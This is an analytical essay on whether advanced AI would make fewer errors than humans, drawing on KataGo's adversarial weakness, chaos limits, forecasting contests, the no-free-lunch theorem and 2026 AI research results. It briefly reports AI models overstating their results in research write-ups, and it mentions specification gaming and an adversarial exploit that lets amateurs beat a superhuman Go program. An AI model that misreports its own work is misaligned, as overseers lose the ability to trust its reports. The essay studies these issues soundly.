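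羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that top players avoid fighting KataGo because, when it starts a fight or leaves an unsafe group undefended, it almost certainly has an answer ready. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of deference, and it is usually wise against KataGo. But a player who always deferred would never try the ring attack, because they would assume KataGo had left the ring undefended on purpose.

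### How much Go programs show about superintelligence

One reply is that KataGo is a narrow program, far from a superintelligence. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested that KataGo's network may be about a thousand times too small to avoid most such flaws. The commenter also doubted that an AI that kept improving itself would stay unchanged while someone spent months attacking a copy, so an attack that worked on one version might fail on the next.

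A more basic difference is that the hydrogen example depends on the aliens being able to follow any line of thought that a human can, and KataGo can't do this. It can't read an article about its weakness or reason about why an opponent is building an odd shape. A superintelligence could do both, and could also attack copies of itself to find its flaws first. So the KataGo results don't refute the claim that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to humans, but they show that great skill at a task isn't enough to support it. The claim needs further evidence, for example that the AI can find and repair its own weaknesses before others exploit them.

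Other commenters expected the problem to be much more general. They pointed out that similar attacks work on image classifiers, and that many people would once have predicted that vastly superhuman Go programs would be immune. Tseng and colleagues add that a robust system should be unusually easy to build for Go, because the rules allow an attacker few options and the programs train against an opponent from the start. Attackers have far more options against an AI that works with text, images and people. Greater intelligence might still solve the problem, but nobody has shown how much would be enough.

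### Whether the threshold matters

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in the discussion on Arbital's page. He argued that efficiency roughly means being "smarter in every way" than humans, whereas most arguments about superintelligence need only an AI that is smarter in some ways. He saw no sudden change in the safety problem or in an AI's economic value when it stops making errors that humans can detect. The main change, in his view, is that humans find it harder to contribute anything useful. Someone replying on the same page defended efficiency as a likely result of enough cognitive power, but conceded that people often assume it when their conclusion needs much less.

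Christiano's point is right about average error rates. An AI that makes a hundredth as many errors as a doctor is a great improvement even if a nurse can predict some of the errors that remain. But the last few predictable errors matter much more when someone is trying to make the AI fail. KataGo's flaw hardly affected its results in normal games, but it let an amateur beat it repeatedly. Predictable errors also matter for human oversight, because a reviewer who knows about them can improve on the AI's decisions, whereas if there are none, a reviewer with no extra information can only make its estimates worse on average.

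### Errors that nobody could predict

Even a perfectly efficient AI could make very large errors. Suppose an AI forecasts the height of each year's worst flood so that engineers can decide how high to build a wall. Its forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, by similar amounts, and nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. The AI is efficient whether its typical error is a centimetre or three metres, but an error of three metres could leave the wall too low and the town flooded. Some of these errors may be impossible to reduce, and others may arise because conditions have changed in ways that neither the AI nor anyone else foresaw.

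Markets have the same problem. For example, a share might have a 99% chance of rising by $1 this month and a 1% chance of falling by $99. The expected gain and expected loss are both 99 cents, so nobody can expect to profit from buying or selling it. An investor could still hold it for years, making $1 almost every month, before losing $99 at once. Arbital compares such strategies to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Even if everyone knew that the crash would come eventually, the price would still be efficient, because nobody could predict the month.

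## The case that many tasks leave little room for improvement

Some errors are irreducible because no predictor can get the information needed to avoid them. The simplest example is a fair coin toss. In the long run nobody can call it correctly more than half the time, and a superintelligence that had to call before the toss would do no better than a child. If many important tasks resemble the coin toss, an AI could be far more capable than humans and still make nearly as many mistakes.

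Most tasks mix irreducible error with error that greater ability could remove. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to call heads every time, which is wrong on 30% of tosses. Someone who calls heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest will be wrong 42% of the time. Of those 42 percentage points, 30 are irreducible and 12 are headroom, the gap between this person's performance and the best possible.

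Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why a task may leave little room to improve on human performance. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even an unlimited intelligence would do it badly. Chess is neither, since it is hard for people but machines play it much better. Heninger and Johnson study the second kind of task, mainly using chaos theory, which deals with systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially.

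### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out such a limit for a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces between three round disks arranged in a triangle. The table has no slope or friction, so the ball's path follows from simple geometry. The path is still hard to predict because the disks are curved. Two balls on parallel paths very close together will hit a disk at slightly different points, leave at slightly different angles, and drift apart until they reach the next disk.

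Call the gap between the two paths δ, the radius of each disk R, and the shortest distance between disks L. The gap moves the point of impact around the disk by an angle of at least δ/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2δ/R. By the time they have travelled a distance L, they are at least 2Lδ/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, which makes the factor 5, so after N bounces:

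$$\delta_N \geq 5^N \, \delta_0$$

If the gap starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹² (about 244 million), to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Starting with a smaller gap would not help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, and the prediction fails after a similar number of bounces.

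Real equipment is much less precise than this, so better measurement would help a little:

| Uncertainty in the ball's starting position | Bounces until it exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 4 |
| 0.0001 mm | 8 |
| 0.0000001 mm (about an atom) | 12 |

The measurements in each row are a thousand times more precise than those in the row above, which adds only about 4.3 predictable bounces (5 to the power of 4.3 is roughly 1,000). Heninger acknowledges that a superintelligence with better cameras might predict eight bounces where people could not. It could not predict more bounces by thinking harder about the same measurements.

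Weather behaves in much the same way. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere have steadily improved at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than a table of the usual weather for that place and season. If measurement errors doubled every two days, for example, a forecaster would need measurements a thousand times more accurate to forecast 20 days further ahead. Averages often remain predictable, so a farmer can find out how wet July usually is, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next July.

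### Missing information and other limits

Error can also be irreducible in systems that are not chaotic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses problems that persist however much data of the same kind a researcher collects. Suppose a pollster contacts 1,000 people, 670 reply, and 60% of those who reply support a new law. If none of the 330 who didn't reply support it, total support is 40%, and if all of them do, it is 73%. Contacting a million people would give the same range if the same share replied. American election polls often have response rates below 2%, so without further assumptions they reveal almost nothing about the whole electorate.

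A doctor who gives a patient one drug never finds out what another would have done. Randomised trials help, but some patients drop out or stop taking their pills. Dominitz and Manski conclude that only different data or further assumptions can fill the resulting gaps in knowledge, and they see no sign that the dominant kind of AI will fill them better than humans do.

They also think that human researchers handle missing data badly, often by assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. If so, there is room for improvement here too. An AI could report the full range of results consistent with the data, or work out which hospital records would narrow it.

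Genewein and colleagues give a broader list of limits that would bind even a superintelligence.

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending information faster than light, or computing without bounds on speed, energy and storage |
| Real time | Hurrying an experiment that no simulation can replace, such as one on a living body or an economy |
| Physical manipulation | Building every imaginable arrangement of matter, or building anything without time and energy |
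| Observability and control | Complete knowledge of the world, or measurements of unlimited precision |
| Computational complexity | Solving every problem quickly, since some may need impractical amounts of computing |
| Logic | Proving every mathematical truth, or finding a method that can tell of any program whether it will ever stop |

These limits differ greatly in how relevant they are to ordinary mistakes. The physical bounds on computing are so far beyond any existing machine that we can't use them to judge whether humans are near the best possible performance. Limits on measurement, as in the pinball example, matter much more, and so does the time that real-world processes take. If a drug causes liver damage only after five years, and no simulation is good enough to reveal it, even a superintelligence may have to wait five years to find out.

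The limits from complexity theory usually concern the worst case, so they are weaker than they look. Finding the shortest delivery route through hundreds of towns may be impractical in general, but a good program can usually find one nearly as short. Genewein and colleagues add that the whole list of limits rarely settles whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a human brain. The list shows that limits exist, but not how far below them people are.

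### Forecasting, persuasion and long-term plans

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks involve a lot of error that no amount of skill can remove, and that human performance is already "essentially near that limit". Computers dominate chess, they say, because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do.

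They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because participants in tests of AI persuasion tend to have little to lose by being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

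Chaos may also limit how well an AI could persuade people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers an AI that tests thousands of arguments on a simulation of someone's brain, then uses the one that worked. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with uncertainty growing in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon diverge from the original. But con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains, by knowing what people tend to fall for. AI Impacts concedes that it has not checked how far the best human manipulators can get.

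Humans also have weaknesses other than slowness. The doctors in Wu and colleagues' study, for example, left out good advice that a chatbot had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people have weaknesses such as limited patience and poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen), but are unsure how much allowance to make for them. The allowance matters a great deal, because even if an AI beats human forecasters only because it never gets bored or overconfident, it still makes fewer errors.

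Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply a similar argument to strategy. They expect AI to surpass humans in many technical and creative fields, but think its advantage will shrink as plans reach further into the future. A sophisticated model can far outperform a simple rule of thumb over short periods, but uncertainty grows with time until both do about equally badly. They imagine two competing firms, one run by an AI and the other by a human with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the AI chief executive would have much advantage.

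Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man and economists about 1.0, while chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

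This is weak evidence about AI. Lawyers and judges scored 0.9, almost the same as the chief executives of large companies. AI Impacts points out that companies may trade some intelligence for charisma when they choose a chief executive, which would produce the same pattern even if intelligence were very useful in the job. It accepts that AI's advantage in long-term planning may be smaller than many people expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero.

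### Doing well without predicting

Each of these arguments uses the difficulty of prediction as evidence that success is difficult, but people regularly succeed at things they can't predict. Heninger says that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well, and wait for it to roll back. They avoid the disks as much as they can. Their skill is largely in choosing shots that don't require an impossible prediction.

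A capable AI could prepare for events it can't predict, as hospitals do. No hospital can know which of its patients will have a cardiac arrest tonight, but putting a defibrillator on every ward would reduce deaths without improving its predictions. So a high rate of irreducible error in prediction does not imply a high rate of avoidable harm, provided that some affordable plan works however the uncertainty turns out. Sometimes no such plan exists, as when an investor has to put everything into one of two companies.

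People can also control some things they can't predict. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapidly shaking its pivot up and down can hold it upright without anyone tracking where the rods are. Other chaotic systems can be steered with small pushes, because these have large effects, but the controller must keep measuring and correcting. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to steer the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the plan every day. Control is harder still against an opponent, who can act at random so that the controller can't anticipate the next move.

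A small edge may be enough to win a contest that involves many similar decisions. Someone who wins 51% of even-money bets is wrong almost as often as someone guessing at random, and after 100 equal bets is only slightly more likely than not to be ahead. After 10,000 such bets, the chance of being ahead is about 98%. So even where accuracy can't improve much, a small improvement can make a very large difference to the results of a trader or an insurer, who makes thousands of similar decisions. It would help a government much less in a single decision about whether to go to war.

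A reader of Barak and Edelman objected that an AI would need only one brilliant long-term strategy to gain a decisive advantage, so they would have to show that every such strategy fails. This overstates what they must show, because the AI would also have to know beforehand which strategy would work. But Barak and Edelman can't rule out that some strategies are both brilliant and predictable enough to rely on.

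The argument from chaos may also rule out things that people have already done. Human planners face the same chaos, yet they have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon. AI has little room to improve on people only if they have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory can't show that they have. It can prove that nobody will predict the thirteenth bounce, but measuring how close people are to the best possible election forecast requires comparing them with a better forecaster, or at least a different one.

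### What the forecasting contests show

Of Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions, the one about forecasting is better to test, because events eventually show who was right. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular Cup in which people and AI systems compete on the same questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026, AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place and half of the top ten. In the September result, AI took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

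Winning the Cup takes persistence as well as judgement. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, and also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so all 36 entrants who beat it had answered at least that many. A bot that enters every forecast automatically has an advantage over people who have to fit forecasting around their jobs. Luck can also have a large effect on the results of a single tournament.

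Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which the professionals answered 99 questions, on matters such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie:

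| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with either side having a real lead of about six points. The tie also depends on comparing the professionals with only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

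Results on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute reported that AI models had probably matched superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes this. It objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to the news.

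*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to that worry. Some ForecastBench questions show forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. None of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had reliably beaten that price, and the two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Two forecasters who both mostly copied the market would also tie, so we can infer little about skill from parity on these questions. But the failure to reliably beat the price is consistent with it already being near the best possible forecast.

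Some people say their AI systems already forecast better than humans can. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes two founders of AI forecasting companies. One said they had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and the other said they had beaten the stock market by 25%. Alexander, who met both, believes them. Steady profits of this size would be strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level, because a market price already combines the judgement of many people with money at stake. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a bot can also profit by reacting to news a few seconds before anyone else, which requires speed more than foresight.

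### A ceiling or a stage on the way up

If human forecasters are close to the limit, AI should improve quickly until it matches them and then stop. Otherwise, it should go on to surpass them, as chess programs did. We would expect a tie at some point in either case, and the bots have tied for only two seasons, so it is too early to tell which is happening. The small change between spring and summer might be the start of a plateau, but it could easily be due to chance.

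More seasons would help test whether there is a ceiling. If bots kept improving at other tasks for several years but still only tied with the professionals, a ceiling would become the more likely explanation. Several clear wins in a row would refute it, at least for questions of that kind. But clearly detecting a true advantage of two points a question would take roughly ten times as much data as the summer round provided. The questions would also need to look further ahead, because those in the spring round all resolved within about five months and a ceiling might appear only over longer periods.

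A quicker test is whether the professionals and the bots give the same forecasts. If both were at the ceiling, their forecasts would match, because each question has only one best probability given the available information. Suppose two events both happen. The professionals gave the first a 90% chance and the second 50%, and the bots gave the reverse. A common scoring method squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Both sides average 0.13, but someone who averaged their forecasts and gave each event a 70% chance would score 0.09.

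Under that scoring rule, whenever two forecasters tie but disagree, the average of their forecasts beats both by a quarter of their average squared disagreement. Metaculus already has the forecasts needed for this calculation. A large disagreement would show that both teams could still improve, though not that AI could do so without human help. If the two teams nearly always agreed, they might be close to the limit of possible accuracy, or they might be reading the same news and making the same mistakes.

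## The case that ability stays uneven across tasks

Some critics expect AI's ability to stay uneven, far above humans on some tasks and below them on others, a pattern many people call jaggedness. For example, an AI that beat every human forecaster might still be a poor surgeon or negotiator. These critics deny that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could pass humans at everything.

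### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in his essay "The Myth of Superhuman AI" that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, and that neither humans nor AIs will have general-purpose minds. Erik Hoel, who lists Kelly's objections in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, largely agrees.

But the claim that AI would make fewer errors at nearly every task doesn't depend on a single scale. We can see that an adult is better than a toddler at arithmetic, cooking and crossing the road without combining the three into one score, and we could also compare AI with people one task at a time. Kelly's objection works better against the common assumption that an AI far ahead of humans at Go or mathematics must be about to overtake them at everything else.

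Hoel also argues from evolution that a mind that is best at everything is impossible, for the same reason that no creature could be the fittest in every environment. Such a creature would have to resist heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. It could not exist, because adapting to one environment usually makes a creature less fit in others.

A reader of Hoel's essay replied that humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a limit beyond which getting better at one task means getting worse at another, but humans could be far below it. Software also avoids some of the trade-offs that animals face. An orca can't swap its fins for legs, but an AI can run a chess program when it needs to play chess and then close it.

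François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argued in 2017 that all known intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised for being human. He doubted that a human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky accepts that humans are not absolutely general, but points out that they have walked on the Moon, which an octopus could not do. He would also expect people to learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control panel, much as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

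In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree with Chollet and go further, arguing that humans feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess, since even Magnus Carlsen loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

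This is an odd argument against the claim that AI will surpass humans. If Carlsen is bad at chess, the best surgeons may be bad at surgery by the same standard, which would leave machines plenty of room to do better. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. They expect specialised systems to get there, because a system that concentrates its computing power on one task can usually beat one that spreads the same power over many. If they are right, the best AI for tax law and the best AI for surgery will be different programs, but each could still make fewer errors than the human it replaces.

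### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel, Chollet, and Goldfeder and colleagues all cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about search. A problem *f* gives each of a finite number of options a score from a finite set. An algorithm examines the options one at a time, never repeating one, and can use the scores it has seen to decide where to look next. For any two such algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any number of tries *m*, and any list *d* of *m* scores:

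$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

The left side adds up, over every possible problem, the probability that the first algorithm will get exactly that list of scores. The right side does the same for the second algorithm. Since the totals are equal for every list, neither algorithm gets better scores on average when every possible problem counts equally.

Three drawers are enough to show this. Each drawer either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Each player may open two drawers. Anna opens the left drawer first. If it holds a coin, she opens the middle drawer next. Otherwise, she opens the right one. Ben always opens the middle and right drawers.

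| Left, middle, right (1 = coin) | Coins Anna finds | Coins Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Anna adapts to what she finds and Ben doesn't, but they find the same number of coins across all eight arrangements. If whoever hides the coins always fills the drawers from the left, only the first four arrangements can occur. Anna finds five coins in those and Ben finds three, so Anna is the better searcher in that case.

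Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that our world has patterns, and he illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads in a row, the chance of a fifth is 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will get close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses, and it will adjust just as well if the figure is 7%. The rule would be useless only if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely. In such a world, even a thousand heads in a row would not change the chance of heads on the next toss, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

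The no-free-lunch theorem averages performance over all possible problems, and almost all of these are noise. Of all the sequences of a thousand coin tosses, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a computer program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. A superintelligence would predict such noise no better than a person would. The theorem does rule out an AI that beats humans at every conceivable task, because doing better on some tasks means doing worse on others. But the AI could do worse only at predicting patternless sequences that nobody needs to predict, and still beat humans at nearly every task they care about.

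### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a more practical reason to expect unevenness:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example would not help much, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. A company can't tell whether its simulation of an unfamiliar task is realistic, and success often depends on how customers or voters will react, which nobody knows until they do.
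5. So AI will become superhuman at most tasks only by doing them in the real world.

For most jobs, the internet has plenty of advice and commentary but few records of anyone doing the work step by step. Reed compares training on this material to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code people have published is the work itself. Even in programming, a good test score can mislead. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test.

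Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and the conclusion is only about how and how soon it will arrive. Companies are already putting AI to work across the economy, which should produce some of the missing data. The first premise is also too strong, at least for people. Every new American president takes office with little or no practice at the job and has to rely on skills from other jobs. Reed's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether AI can carry skills from one task to another as well as people can. Reed doubts that it can, partly because companies seem to build practice environments one at a time, with an engineer spending a week on a single failure.

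Some earlier arguments of this kind look weaker now that AI systems converse fluently. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that nobody could obtain adequate training material for language, because human conversation is too complex to model. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that an AI could converse without a perfect model.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest that data is scarcest for mental processes that leave few traces, such as noticing that a plan is failing. They asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but most often filled it with impossible positions. They had already loaded chess software that could have caught the mistake, but didn't use it. Mineault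 and colleagues expect later models to fix this particular failure, but think it will remain hard to predict which tasks models will fail at.

### Tasks that need a human

Some tasks would remain impossible for AI however capable it became, because they require a human to do them. For example, a car can go faster than any sprinter but can't win the Olympic 100 metres, because only humans can compete.

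An AI might weigh the evidence in a trial better than any juror, but a jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's fellow citizens. Elected representatives have to live under the laws they vote for. Reed's example of a task with no practice data, becoming president of the United States, is also partly a matter of who is eligible, since even a brilliant AI campaigner could not legally hold the office. A country could change these rules, but whether it should depends more on what makes a government legitimate than on who would make fewer mistakes.

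A friend who sits with you in hospital has given up an evening to be there, and may one day need you to do the same. An AI could be available at any hour and give wiser advice, and some people would be happy to call it a friend. But people who care about the sacrifice wouldn't get it from an AI.

These are exceptions to the claim about nearly every task, but they don't show that humans make fewer errors. They are also narrower than they seem, because representatives spend much of their time reading bills and answering letters, and an AI could do that work better without holding a seat.

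### The results of 2026

AI's most impressive successes in 2026 were in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes below any number can stray from a standard estimate. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released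 in September.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Explaining the proof has gone much less well than finding it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

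AI did less well at research on AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, finish research work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, the agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

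The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method. In November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

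### Whether AI does best where results are easy to check

When a task's results can be checked, AI gets the kind of quick feedback that helped it master Go, and users can discard its failures. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems that month. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made publishable progress on about 9%. That is an excellent result if mathematicians can tell which 9% to keep. A hospital could not use an adviser with the same record, because its doctors would not know which advice to follow.

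Checking takes work even in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

Other results fit this explanation. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions in a science test but 25% on the test's open-ended research tasks. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which a program ran and scored ideas proposed by AI models. By building on the ideas that scored well, the system found a training method that reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one.

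OpenAI's figures fit this explanation less well. The agents were worst at writing code for running models, which engineers can check by running it. Someone monitoring a training run, by contrast, may not find out for days that they missed a problem. Epoch AI's task could also be checked, by trying the new training method and measuring the gain. Perhaps checking helps most when it is quick and cheap. A model can submit thousands of attempted proofs to Lean, but testing one training method may take hours on expensive computers. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from a few success rates how much of the pattern is due to checking.

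### Whether the gaps are closing

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success at tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

AI also seems to be contributing more of the ideas. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers said that the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from humans, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, while the newer Fable introduced new ideas.

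*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that the human advantage has been shrinking on one test after another. On GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people, humans scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 scored 15%, but later systems have scored much higher. AI is still much weaker at physical work, and the paper cites a 2026 report that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

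AI models can complete much longer tasks than they used to, but their success rate still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues calculate that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person four minutes about half the time, while Anthropic's Mythos can do the same for tasks that take a person 16 hours, a 240-fold increase. But a model that succeeds at 80% of tasks of a certain length succeeds at only 50% of tasks about five times as long, and this has been true since GPT-4. For people, the same drop occurs when tasks are about 25 times as long. Mineault and colleagues suspect that people do better because they notice their mistakes along the way and recover from them.

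AI's ability could stay uneven forever without leaving humans ahead at anything. Suppose an AI is four times as good as people at proving theorems and a quarter as good at negotiating, and that it doubles its ability at both every year. After two years it will be 16 times as good as people at theorems and as good as them at negotiating. Relative to people, it will still be 16 times better at theorems than at negotiating, as it was at the start, but people will no longer be ahead at either.

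Humans will stay ahead at a task only if AI stops improving at it or improves too slowly to catch up. OpenAI could test this by giving its agents the same set of tasks every few months and publishing the results for each type of task. If the agents' success rate at writing the code that runs OpenAI's models stayed near 25% for several years while their success rates on other tasks kept rising, that would be good evidence of a lasting gap.

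## How AI and human error rates compare where both have been measured

Researchers have measured how often both AI and people make mistakes at a few tasks. In forecasting contests, for example, the best bots now tie with professionals. Comparisons in driving and breast cancer screening are more useful for judging harm, because mistakes there can kill people. An AI's error rate means little without the human rate for comparison, and people make far fewer mistakes at familiar tasks than scores on AI tests might suggest.

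### How rarely people fail

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), alyssavance estimated how often people make a fatal mistake in several dangerous activities. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions.

| Activity | Assumed chances to make a fatal error | Estimated rate of fatal errors |
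|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Flying an airliner | 100 per flight | 1 in 1 billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
| Shooting as a hobby | 1 per round fired | 1 in 20 million |

At the time, the best programs for reading handwritten digits, an easy test, got about 99.9% right, or one error in a thousand. Redwood Research, an AI safety group working on worst-case performance, had reached about 99.997% with its text generators. On these figures, drivers were about 300,000 times as reliable as Redwood's systems.

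The number of decisions per mile is a guess, but a bigger problem is that the two rates count errors differently. A test counts every digit that a program misreads, while the death rate leaves out mistakes that kill no one, such as drifting out of lane and steering back. Even adding only non-fatal crashes raises the human error rate a great deal. Human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the urban areas that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). At 100 decisions per mile, that is one crash in 25 million decisions, which is about 400 times the rate of fatal errors but still far below one in a thousand.

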